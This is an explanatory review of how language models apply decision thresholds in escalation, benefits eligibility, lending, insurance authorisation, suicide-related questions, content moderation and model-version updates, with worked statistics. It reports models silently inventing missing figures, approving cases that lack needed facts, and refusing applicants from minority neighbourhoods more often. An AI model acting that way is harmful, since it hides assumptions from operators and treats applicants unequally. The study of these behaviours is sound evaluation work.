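Fine-tuning makes models respond much more reliably to stated costs, within limits. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on written-out calculations for six cost ratios between 2 and 50. Each calculation derives the error rate from the accuracy in the prompt and multiplies it by the cost ratio, and the decision is to escalate if the result is above 1. The trained model made 98 to 100 percent of its decisions correctly on every dataset and with every wording, including the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

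When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, performance fell to about 84 percent. The model followed the same steps but made up an accuracy, typically between 75 and 85 percent. This did no harm at extreme cost ratios. A ratio of 50 requires 98 percent accuracy, so the model correctly asked, and a ratio of 2 requires only 50 percent, so it correctly acted. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75 percent, close to the invented figures, and only 48 to 68 percent of decisions were correct. The untrained model did about as well, at 62 percent, when it was given the figure. The training had taught the model to apply a threshold to a given probability, but in practice an agent usually has to estimate that probability itself.

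In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) trained models to use their own estimates instead. They wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets and asked six small models for a probability without mentioning costs, then added two costs and asked for a decision. In one case, a student has failed every first-semester course. Unnecessary support costs 100 and an unprevented dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold for offering support is a dropout probability of 100 / 1,100, or 9.1 percent.

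Without training and limited to short answers, each model made decisions that contradicted the probability it reported in the same answer between a quarter and a half of the time. The reported probabilities also shifted when the prompt mentioned costs, by more than random variation could explain. A stated cost should change a decision only by moving the threshold, but it can also do so by moving the probability estimate.

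The training target for each case was the model's original probability and the action it implied. This teaches consistency but does not make the probability more accurate. After training on worked calculations, three of the models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2 percent of cases when the costs took a familiar form. They did less well when the costs took an unfamiliar form, such as a bet or a guaranteed payment in place of an insurance premium. On wholly new forms, three models did worse after training than before when the prompt simply asked them to reason step by step. The model of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had an easier task, because its prompts always compared the cost of an error with the cost of asking.

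Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues also tested prompts that replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Without both costs, there is no correct threshold, and the right response is to report a probability and name the missing cost. Before fine-tuning, models that answered directly recognised which costs were missing, if any, in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to between 85 and 99.7 percent. Five of the six models did best with two fine-tuned copies, one to check that both costs were present and one to make the decision.

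When a model assumes a value for a missing cost, the person reading its answer can't see that it did so. If the answer identifies the missing cost instead, the operator can choose the value.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

An operator can also set the threshold instead of leaving it to the model. The model outputs a probability, and ordinary software compares it with a cutoff that the operator has calculated from the costs. Like relabelling, this leaves the model's ranking of cases unchanged. If the costs change, the operator changes only the cutoff, and a stricter cutoff never leads to fewer handovers.

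The main concern is then the quality of the probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* collected 16 outputs for each case, including stated probabilities, plain decisions and bets. For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted these outputs accurately, and the stated probability was a relatively good measure of that belief. Weaker models were much less predictable.

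For the small open models, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* obtained a probability by asking, in a new conversation, whether the model's answer was correct. Before rescaling, these probabilities were so poor that at a threshold of 0.75 the models would have scored higher by never answering. After the paper rescaled them using labelled questions and applied a cutoff, the share of questions answered fell from 46 percent at a threshold of 0.5 to 17 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9. With the "I abstain" prompt, the share stayed between 7 and 9 percent across the thresholds. The cutoff scored clearly better than the prompt at 0.5, but at 0.75 the difference was too small to show which was better.

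The rescaling needs enough labelled examples, drawn from questions similar to those the model will answer. For one model, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75, but 200 were enough. When the rescaling was based on one collection of questions and applied to another that covered many obscure facts, the models answered 29 percent of the questions at the same threshold. On average, fewer than three quarters of those answers were right, so the models would again have done better to always abstain.

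Some systems, called decision models, return probabilities instead of text. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) describes their typical use as a decision gate, in which a program accepts the top answer if its probability reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model or a person. *GLiDE* (2026), the paper on one such model, tells users to set the cutoff for yes-or-no questions from the costs of a wrong yes and a wrong no, since 50 percent is right only when the two costs are equal.

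*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) compares the probabilities from Jev, a hosted decision model, with how often Jev was right, so it can be used for a worked example.

| Probability of Jev's answer | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 49 | 43% |
| 50–60% | 65 | 52% |
| 60–70% | 79 | 58% |
| 70–80% | 77 | 68% |
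| 80–90% | 118 | 88% |
| 90–100% | 877 | 98% |

Suppose an error counts as much as four requests for help from a person who always knows the answer. If all of Jev's answers stand, the 146 errors in the table count as much as 584 requests. If the software hands over every answer with a probability below 80 percent, it makes 270 requests and lets through 29 errors, for a total of 386. With a cutoff of 70 percent, the total is 409. The answers between 70 and 80 percent had an average probability of 75.3 percent, just above the theoretical threshold of 75 percent, but only 67.5 percent of them were right, so asking for help was better. With 77 questions in that group, the shortfall could be chance.

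The cutoff also determines how much work is left for people. In *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026), 60 percent of one model's answers met a cutoff of 95 percent, and 98.9 percent of those were right. If staff corrected every error in the other 40 percent, overall accuracy would be 99.3 percent. The model gave the remaining errors a high probability, so no cutoff that saves much work will catch them. The paper recommends separate checks for inconsistent or impossible values. The psychiatric chatbots' stated confidence was likewise high in every emergency they missed.

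General language models may need more preparation before they can serve in such a gate. *Beveridge* (2026) compares a decision model of the same name with five general models of 31 to 675 billion parameters. It reports that none of the five could take over any share of the decisions at a target accuracy of 95 percent, because of how they reported confidence. This is a developer's test of its own product, and it concerns only the top of the confidence scale. If a model gives the same high confidence to right and wrong answers, the software can't use confidence to separate them, even if most of the answers are right.

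*TrialJev* also tested Jev on trial eligibility. On 6,975 patient-trial pairs, Jev's accuracy was 63.9 percent with its original decision rule and 81.3 percent after a correction fitted on separate data. The corrected accuracy matched that of a 27-billion-parameter model trained for the task. The two models ranked the pairs about equally well, so Jev's accuracy under the original rule greatly understated its ability.

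Models can still make different errors after each one's cutoff is tuned for accuracy. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tuned cutoffs for models that matched candidates to jobs. Jev and GPT-6.1 Sol had the same balanced accuracy of 0.589, but Jev identified between 57 and 58 percent of the suitable matches and GPT-6.1 Sol only 46 percent, while GPT-6.1 Sol correctly identified more of the unsuitable ones. An employer who is concerned about missing good candidates would prefer Jev's cutoff. Setting both cutoffs from the costs of missing a suitable match and accepting an unsuitable one would have made that preference explicit.

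The same cutoff can produce different decisions depending on how the question is worded. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, a clearer definition of an emergency removed most of the false alarms with no change to the cutoff. Decisions can also change when the same question is repeated. *TrialJev* reports that 2,638 pairs were accidentally sent to Jev twice. About half got a slightly different probability the second time, and the decision changed for 23 of them.

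## Thresholds for eligibility and for risk of harm

The right threshold for urgency or escalation depends on how serious each kind of error is. For eligibility, a law, contract or protocol already states who qualifies, and the model has a threshold of its own to apply only where the wording is open, as with "substantial", "reasonable" or "medically necessary". Other criteria are exact, such as an income limit or twenty weeks of previous employment. A model that approves someone whose income is over the limit is wrong, whatever threshold it uses.

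*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a study of unemployment insurance conducted with Colorado's labour department, includes a case with both kinds of criterion. A worker quits after their employer cuts their hourly wage from $35 to $25, in an area where the job normally pays $32 to $38. To qualify, the worker must have objected to the cut, which is a question of fact, and the cut must have been "unreasonable", which is a question of judgment. The state's guidance lists factors to consider, such as the employer's finances and whether colleagues took the same cut, but sets no percentage. A model's threshold is the new wage at which it starts to call the cut unreasonable, and an evaluator could find it by lowering the new wage in steps from $34 to $20.

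American states are already bringing AI into the administration of public benefits, as Axios reported in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Most tests of models on these benefits measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model is generous or strict. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which asks about the federal food benefit SNAP, the best model in June was Claude Fable 5, with 71.7 percent of answers correct. Vals AI has since retired that version because scores had saturated.

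Evidence on how models read open terms such as "reasonable" and "substantial" is thin and comes mostly from outside benefits law. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models judge scenarios against 56 rules written for AI systems. Whether a model read a rule broadly or narrowly depended on the rule as well as the model. For a rule about a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than 85 percent of scenarios. A model may therefore read "reasonable" broadly and "substantial" narrowly.

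*Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked a range of models yes-or-no questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language. Some gave the same answer to most questions whatever the scenario, and all were inconsistent when the wording changed. These results show disagreement, but not the point at which a model's answer switches. Judges have nonetheless begun to consult models on such terms. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes an American appeal judge who asked one whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour at 98 degrees Fahrenheit. The judge learns little from a single yes, because the model might also say yes at 75 degrees and ten minutes, in which case it would be applying a much broader idea of harm than the question suggested.

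### Deciding when a fact is missing

Even when a criterion is exact, someone has to judge whether the evidence in an incomplete file is good enough to rule on. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, tested models on this judgement using South Korea's rules for gynaecological cancer drugs. They wrote three cases for each of 74 treatments: one that met every condition, one that broke a condition, and one that left out a necessary fact. For example, the insurer pays for topotecan used alone in recurrent cervical cancer only as a second treatment, so if the file doesn't say which treatment this is, the right answer is "undeterminable". The prompt defined all three answers, and each model received the official guideline.

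| Model | Incomplete cases called eligible | Called ineligible | Called undeterminable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.4% | 1.4% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.9% | 1.4% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 41.9% | 2.7% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.6% | 0% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.3% | 0% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 5.4% | 44.6% |

Of the models' 196 wrong answers about incomplete cases, 188 approved the treatment. The models withheld judgement on 56 percent of incomplete cases and, wrongly, on only 2 percent of complete ones. If withholding counts as the "yes" answer, the signal detection formulas give a *d′* of about 2.2 and a *c* of about +0.9. With the same *d′* and a neutral threshold, the models would have withheld judgement on about 86 percent of incomplete cases and about 14 percent of complete ones.

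A reluctance to withhold can't be the whole explanation, though. For uterine cancer, where a single treatment can have up to eleven conditions, the models recognised only 16.7 percent of incomplete cases. Seo and colleagues also found that errors were concentrated in the parts of the guideline with nested conditions. The models may have made a reading error there, failing to notice that a condition applied. Instructing them to check each condition step by step produced no significant improvement.

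Afane and colleagues found a similar readiness to decide in the Colorado study. They gave four AI platforms the state's statutes and its guidance for adjudicators, then removed legally necessary facts from some of the cases. The platforms averaged 15 percent accuracy on those cases because they usually ruled anyway. More elaborate prompts raised accuracy on incomplete cases but also made the systems withhold decisions on clear ones, which is the pattern a shifted threshold would produce. A procedure that made the model list the missing facts before deciding reached 89 percent accuracy overall, so it probably both moved the threshold and improved the systems' ability to tell complete cases from incomplete ones.

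### Trial places and scarce housing

Clinical trial criteria can be marked "unknown" as well as "met" or "unmet". In *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (2025), which matched patients to trials from their health records, many of the coordinators who used the system were unwilling to rule a patient out without checking for themselves. The paper does not specify where the line between "unmet" and "unknown" should lie. *Smart Trial* (2025), which tried to recruit participants from social media posts, found signs that models favour "unknown", as they scored best on criteria for which that was usually the right label. This is weak evidence, because a model that always answered "unknown" would show the same pattern, but it contrasts with the readiness to approve in the Korean cases. Social media posts omit most of the information a trial protocol requires, so the gaps may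 be harder to overlook.

The systems in *TrialJev*, which judged synthetic patients, also switched to "eligible" at different points. For the systems that return scores, the paper therefore corrects the decision rules on separate data and compares the systems again. This comparison still can't isolate a threshold for open terms, because trial protocols mix numerical limits with matters of judgement, and some of the disagreement may be errors on exact criteria.

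Reference answers can hide differences in threshold. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) built its reference answers from five differently worded versions of one eligibility policy. In one version, the question was whether the patient was still a plausible candidate, and in another, whether the chart established that every requirement was met. A pair entered the test only if all five versions produced a definite verdict. This gives cleaner labels but discards the pairs on which the wording mattered, which are the most likely to lie near a threshold.

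Some benefits have no threshold of this kind because there aren't enough places. When a city has 50 units of supported housing and 400 applicants, it goes down a ranked list until the units are full, so only the order matters. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, had models compare pairs of households in the homelessness records of St. Louis and combined the choices into a full ranking. The rankings differed between runs of one model, between models, and from the official vulnerability scores, and they predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than those scores did. Changing a cutoff would not fix these problems, which reflect either poor ranking or a disagreement about what should count as need.

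### A racial gap in credit-score points

Lending has the best example of a result in the units of the case. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, a paper first released in 2024, took 1,000 real American mortgage applications and made six copies of each, with the applicant listed as Black or white and a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each one. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for identical white ones. A rise of one standard deviation in credit score, or 61 points, raised approval by 4.3 percentage points. The racial gap was therefore worth

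(8.5 / 4.3) × 61 ≈ 120 credit-score points.

Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the average was about 52 points. For the interest rate offered, the paper gives both 22 and 24 as the average.

This unit is far easier to grasp than a difference in percentages, but the figure of 120 is less reliable than it looks, because it averages two very different slopes. The published coefficients imply that 61 extra credit points raised approval by about 6.7 percentage points for Black applicants but by only 1.9 for white applicants, most of whom the model approved anyway. The gap in approval rates therefore shrank as scores rose, from 13.3 percentage points at a credit score of 654 to an implied 3.7 at 776. At the average score, a Black applicant would need about 77 more credit points to match a white applicant's approval rate, while a white applicant would have to lose more than 250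 to fall to the Black applicant's rate, which is far outside the range tested. Estimating a separate response curve and crossing point for each group would avoid this ambiguity.

The models also differed in overall leniency. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 58 percent of the applications, while the two Llama 3 models approved 99 to 100 percent of the same set. Real lenders had approved 92 percent of the original applications. Approval rates alone don't show whether these differences reflect thresholds or poor judgement. The smaller Llama model never refused anyone, so its threshold could be anywhere below the weakest application. Bowen and colleagues ran the experiment in April 2024, and none of the eight models is current.

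### Testing for a threshold that differs by group

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the newest mortgage audit, uses matched pairs. It presented each of 8,373 real applications twice, once with its actual neighbourhood, where Black, Hispanic or Asian residents were concentrated, and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were identical in both versions, and the prompt never stated the applicant's race.

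McNemar's test suits this design because it uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If *b* is the number of applications refused only in the minority neighbourhood and *c* the number refused only in the white one, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose 150 of 1,000 pairs change in the first direction and 50 in the second. The statistic is 100² / 200 = 50, whereas without a real difference it would average about 1. Random inconsistency changes answers about equally often in both directions, so it doesn't produce a high value on its own.

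Three of the four small open models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often in most of the 15 combinations of state and group. The average gap in refusal rates was 12.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for a version of it adapted to finance, and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.6 for the fourth model, Mistral-7B. Llama refused 54.7 percent of applications for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 34.0 percent of their counterparts.

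These percentages depend on the applicants as well as the models. Lenders had refused every application in the sample, so the sample probably contains more weak applications than a bank normally sees, and more of them may lie near a model's threshold. The prompts also lacked credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a study of human lenders, found a racial gap in refusals of only 1 to 2 points after accounting for observable risk factors, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least some of that gap. The comparison with the models is loose because the human study covers a different mix of applicants and nobody can change a real applicant's race while holding everything else fixed.

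To express a group difference in the units of the case, an evaluator can combine matched pairs with a ladder. Let *x* be the credit score and let *g* be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The fitted curve is

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x* + *b*₂*g* + *b*₃*gx*.

If *b*₃ is zero, the two curves have the same slope, and the group's crossing point is higher by −*b*₂/*b*₁. With *b*₁ = 0.04 per point and *b*₂ = −0.8, the group needs 20 more points. If *b*₃ isn't zero, the slopes differ, which means the model's decisions follow the credit score more closely for one group than for the other, and a single number of points can't describe that difference.

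*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses a related method that works even when every decision is the same. It restricts a model to two answers, approve or deny, and subtracts the model's internal score for one from its score for the other. The decision changes where this margin is zero. Comparing the margins of Black and white applicants within each band of credit scores can show that one group is closer to denial even when the model approves both.

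None of these tests can distinguish between a model that accepts less risk from one group and a model that estimates that group's risk as higher. The reasons given for refusals in the neighbourhood audit suggest a higher risk estimate. When the finance-adapted model refused both versions of an application, it cited credit history more often for the minority neighbourhood, although the prompt contained no credit information. Mistral showed almost no gap in its decisions, but it gave the catch-all reason "other" in 51.3 percent of refusals for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 7.7 percent for their counterparts. Stated reasons may not be the true causes of a refusal, but applicants have to address them before applying again.

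Instructions not to discriminate had mixed effects. Adding "You should use no bias" to the prompt removed GPT-4 Turbo's gap in approvals and cut its gap in interest rates by about 60 percent. In the newer audit, an instruction to ignore the neighbourhood reduced Llama's gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised Qwen's from 4.1 to 4.6, and telling Llama to act as a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1. Model size or prompt format may explain the difference between the audits. Agarwal and colleagues used a prompt layout that three of the four models were not trained on, which could have weakened the instructions.

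Details other than race can also affect a decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Gemma 3 12B approved loan applications written in flawless English about 3.5 percentage points more often than the same applications with language errors. Its written reasoning mentioned the language in about 1 percent of cases.

### One patient and an insurer's decision

Evidence on group differences in insurance authorisation comes largely from one model and one invented patient. In *Disparities in AI-Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o act as an insurer's medical reviewer for a person with tongue cancer. The model could authorise either a complex tissue transplant from the forearm or a simpler skin graft. The researchers deliberately left out the facts needed to settle the choice and ran each patient profile 100 times. GPT-4o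 chose the transplant for 60 percent of 30-year-old white men and 30 percent of 30-year-old Black men.

When the researchers added details of the tumour and a statement that the transplant should give better function, GPT-4o chose the transplant in 99 to 100 percent of runs for every combination of age, sex and race. The difference between groups may have remained. On the logistic scale, a shift that lowers a probability from 60 to 30 percent lowers 99.5 percent only to 98.3 percent, a difference too small to detect with 100 runs. The added facts made the bias harmless for this patient by moving the case away from the threshold. Another patient's case could still be close to the threshold, even with complete records.

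The direction of the difference was also unstable. When the profile included social status, the high-status Black patient received the transplant in 57 percent of runs and the high-status white patient in 24 percent. The article's text reports that high-status Asian patients did best, but its table gives them 40 percent. These numbers look like the result of a borderline decision that shifts with almost any detail in the prompt, and a fixed penalty for each group can't explain them. It would take tests with many different patients to find out whether some groups fare worse on average.

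### Questions about suicide

Decisions about harm rely almost entirely on open terms. A chatbot asked about suicide has to judge whether the question is dangerous enough to decline. A direct answer can help someone die, while a refusal can turn away a worried parent or a student.

In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and colleagues compared this judgement with clinicians' risk ratings. They put each of 30 questions to ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100 times, for 9,000 responses in total. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions that clinicians rated as very low in risk, and all three chatbots declined to answer those rated as very high. For questions rated between these extremes, whether the chatbots answered did not match the ratings well.

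Agreement with clinicians on the lowest-risk and highest-risk questions is weak evidence of where a chatbot's threshold lies. A chatbot that declines everything above low risk and one that declines only the gravest questions would both agree with the clinicians at those extremes. Their thresholds would show in the middle of the range, but a mismatch there could also come from poor ranking, if a chatbot answers some dangerous questions and declines milder ones. Plotting how often each chatbot answers against the clinicians' risk ratings could separate the two causes, although 30 questions would give only a rough estimate and the models are no longer current.

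The errors in another study from the same review look more like poor ranking. Compared with mental health staff, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini underrated the most acute cases among military veterans and overrated the least acute. Moving one threshold can't correct errors in both directions. GPT-4o also recommended hospitalization for every veteran, so any admission threshold it has lies below the mildest case in the test.

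In a separate study, *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025), three chatbots rated possible replies to people with suicidal thoughts. All three rated the replies as more appropriate than experts did, by an average of 0.61 to 0.86 points according to *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*. A counselling service that used such a model to screen replies, with a cutoff chosen by experts, would let through some replies that the experts would reject. Overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored better at this task than trained mental health professionals, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored close to untrained school staff.

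### Hate speech and the score behind the flag

Content moderation is unusual because many systems return both a score and a decision, so researchers can look for the threshold between them. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave more than 1.3 million artificial sentences to seven systems: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective API. Most of the sentences combined one of 125 target groups with a hostile phrase, and most of these also included a call to action of varying strength. Every group appeared with the same phrases.

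The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For the six systems that also gave a yes-or-no decision, the researchers fitted logistic curves to find the score at which the answer changed. Mistral's service flagged everything above 0.629, and OpenAI's appeared to start flagging at 0.40.

Mistral's service was the stricter of the two on these sentences, despite its higher cutoff. Half of its scores fell within a band only 0.014 wide near the top of the scale, so it flagged almost everything. Each system scores on its own scale, and 0.6 from one does not mean the same as 0.6 from another. The fitted boundaries describe how a system turns its scores into decisions. Comparing how hostile a sentence must be before each system flags it requires a common horizontal axis, such as human ratings of the sentences.

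Boundaries are more informative within one system, because they show whether the same score leads to the same decision for every target. The boundaries of the general language models varied by target. Mistral Large's was about 0.4 for sentences about Christians and about 0.5 for sentences about Asians. For some slurs, Claude and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence that contained them, so their estimated boundary was effectively zero and is only a bound. Mistral Large's results for slurs are doubtful because it often refused to score those sentences.

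The two moderation services treated groups unequally even though they applied the same cutoff to all of them. OpenAI's service gave an average score of 0.814 to hostile sentences about Christians and 0.417 to the same sentences about "woke people". With a cutoff of 0.40, a sentence about "woke people" has to be more hostile before the service flags it, which an audit of the cutoff alone would not detect.

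A threshold that differs by group would be a fault in lending, but it isn't always one here. Many platforms protect characteristics such as race and religion more than political opinions, and a platform may well want to remove any sentence with a racial slur. Some of the disagreement is about which rule to apply. Claude gave scores of 0.855 to 0.998 to sentences that called a group great people but referred to it by an anti-Black slur, while OpenAI's service gave them 0.018 to 0.142. Claude evidently treated the slur as enough to make a sentence hate speech, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the praise. The prompt deliberately left "hate speech" undefined, so neither reading broke an instruction.

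The newer comparison by Sachdeva and Boudol, in which nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human rater, avoids the problem of private scales by placing models and people on one severity scale. It also used real comments, which can contain irony, coded language and context that make them harder to judge than template sentences. But it measured each model's general severity and did not estimate a separate threshold for each target group. A test could estimate these thresholds on a shared scale by taking real comments that people had already rated, changing only the target group, and fitting a crossing point for each group on the human scale.

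## Checking whether a new model version has moved a threshold

Each of these thresholds applies to one model version, and developers replace versions every few months. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each, and found that newer releases were not generally more accurate, but the direction of their errors changed. In April 2025, o4-mini-high made 140 errors, 96 too urgent and 44 not urgent enough. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode made 217 errors, and all but one were too urgent. A service that switched from the first model to the second would have sent many more people to a doctor unnecessarily, but it would almost never have told someone to stay at home when they needed a doctor.

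### Running the comparison

To check an update, an evaluator gives the old and new versions the same cases, with the same prompt and settings, and examines the cases where the decision changes. Borderline cases are the most informative, because a small shift in a threshold affects only the cases near it. The evaluator also includes some clear cases, because new errors on them suggest that the new version is worse at ranking cases.

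It is safer to choose borderline cases by an expert panel's votes than by the old version's answers. If the set contains only cases that the old version narrowly classed as emergencies, the new version can only agree or give a less urgent answer, so its threshold will seem to have risen even if it hasn't. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar pattern in two updates of small open models, tested on 2,000 exam-style questions with ten runs each. Among the questions that Qwen 2.5 seldom got right, every reliable change in Qwen 3 was an improvement.

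Running the same model version repeatedly shows how many answers change by chance. Weilnhammer and colleagues sent the same psychiatric messages three times to each of 13 chatbots, and a chatbot's three answers all agreed 91.1 percent of the time. Two runs of one chatbot would therefore disagree on about 6 percent of messages, and probably on more of the borderline ones. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of model updates, used such a baseline for opinion-poll questions. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, 27 percent of the answers changed. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8 percent of answers and two runs of the June version on 7.0 percent, so the update caused most of the change.

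Single runs can also miss real changes. For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, Cacioli compared single answers with the results of ten runs. The single answers missed 42 percent of the questions that reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they showed were not reliable. These rates are approximate because the paper gives two different totals for the changed Llama questions, 426 and 591.

With ten runs per version, the evaluator can compare the majority answers or, to catch smaller shifts, the share of runs that gave each answer. Majority answers need a neutral rule for ties. Linzmayer and colleagues resolved ties towards the more urgent level, which is reasonable for measuring accuracy. But if a new version were merely less consistent, it would have more ties, and this rule could make its threshold appear lower.

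The prompt has to stay the same because changing it can change decisions on its own. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of questions about contracts, a different prompt format changed nine of Qwen-3.5-4B's 90 answers, although the model got 68 right both times. But a prompt written for one version may not suit another. In *Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models*, GPT-4o did better than the older GPT-4-Turbo with the original prompt. After the researchers improved the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo scored perfectly in all ten runs and GPT-4o in seven. An operator who plans to rewrite the prompt for the new version should run two tests, one with the old prompt to isolate the effect of the model and one with the new prompt to see what decisions users will get.

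Keeping settings identical across versions can also cause problems. In a small comparison of GPT models in *IatroBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 returned empty replies to 15 of 90 requests, and nearly all of these had used up the 2,048 tokens (word fragments) allowed for an answer. The evaluator should count such failures separately and raise the limit, because a missing answer can't be used to estimate a threshold.

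### Counting changes in each direction

In an invented example, a clinic tests a model update on 300 cases that each have one right answer. The old and new versions both get 240 right, but they give different answers on 50 cases.

| | Answer became more urgent | Answer became less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right now | 22 | 3 |
| Right before, wrong now | 23 | 2 |

McNemar's test, the paired test from the mortgage audit, shows that the new version has a lower threshold but the same accuracy. The rows each add up to 25, so a test of accuracy gives (25 − 25)² / 50 = 0. The columns add up to 45 and 5, so a test of direction gives (45 − 5)² / 50 = 32, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. For borderline cases, a move between the two acceptable levels doesn't affect accuracy, so only the test of direction can detect it.

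Real updates often produce many changes in both directions. Qwen's accuracy in Cacioli's test rose by only 2.8 points, but the paper counted 306 questions as reliably better and 254 as reliably worse. Some of these changes may be due to chance. The paper treated a difference of about two runs in ten as reliable for every question, and chance alone often produces a difference that large when a model gets a question right half the time. But most of the changes were much larger, with a median of nine runs in ten.

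If an update to a triage model changed many urgency ratings, evenly split between more and less urgent, the model would be ranking individual patients differently, but its threshold would have moved little overall. Fitting a response curve to each version would show whether the slope had also changed.

A change in how readily a model gives one answer can look like a loss of knowledge. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and its accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March 2023 to 51.1 percent in June. Half of the numbers were prime, but the June version called about 99 percent of the 1,000 composite, so it was right about almost every composite number and wrong about almost every prime. The June version also stopped writing out its reasoning, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the March version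 was only 59.6 percent accurate, so the missing reasoning probably explains much of the decline.

Predicting which answers an update will make worse would save operators work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to do so using signals such as the model's confidence and the change in its answer probabilities. The best signal depended on the task and the update, so an operator still has to run the cases on the new version.

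### How many cases the test needs

The required number depends on the share of cases that move up, *p*_up, and the share that move down, *p*_down. Write *s* for their sum and *d* for their difference. For a test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift, the number of cases is

*n* = [1.96 √*s* + 0.84 √(*s* − *d*²)]² / *d*².

If 10 percent of cases move up and 4 percent move down, *s* is 0.14 and *d* is 0.06. Then

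*n* = [1.96 × 0.374 + 0.84 × 0.369]² / 0.0036 ≈ 303.

Many studies use about 100 cases or fewer. The psychiatric study used 112, Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60 for ChatGPT Health, and the comparison of 22 ChatGPT models used 45. With 100 cases, the expected result is 10 moves up and 4 down, which gives a non-significant test statistic of 2.6. The power is only about 36 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the net shift runs from about −1 to +13 points, so a non-significant result would not show that the threshold had stayed the same.

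Changes that cancel out make a shift harder to detect. Detecting a net shift of 6 percentage points takes about 129 cases if no cases move down, but 739 if 20 percent move up and 14 percent move down. Using the majority answer from several runs reduces random changes and so the number of cases required, but repeating runs on the same patients can't replace adding new ones.

When only a few responses change between versions, an exact version of McNemar's test treats each change as a coin toss. Chen and colleagues put the same 100 sensitive questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, which answered 2 and 8 of them directly. If six responses became direct and none stopped being direct, the *p*-value is 0.03. If seven became direct and one stopped being direct, it is 0.07. The totals are the same in both cases, so a report needs to give the number of changes in each direction. Over the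 same three months, GPT-4's direct answers fell from 21 to 5.

### Four updates in psychiatric triage

Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of four families. The table also gives the number of less serious cases that each model rated as more urgent than they were. Changes in percentage points are in brackets.

| Older and newer model | Accuracy | Emergencies recognised | Urgent cases called emergencies | Routine cases rated too urgent |
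|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, 4.6 | 62.5%, 57.1% (−5.4) | 26, 28 of 28 (+7.1) | 7, 16 of 28 | 15, 13 of 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 42.9%, 67.9% (+25.0) | 28, 27 of 28 (−3.6) | 22, 18 of 28 | 14, 2 of 28 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.4 | 45.5%, 42.9% (−2.7) | 28, 28 of 28 (0.0) | 20, 21 of 28 | 15, 17 of 28 |
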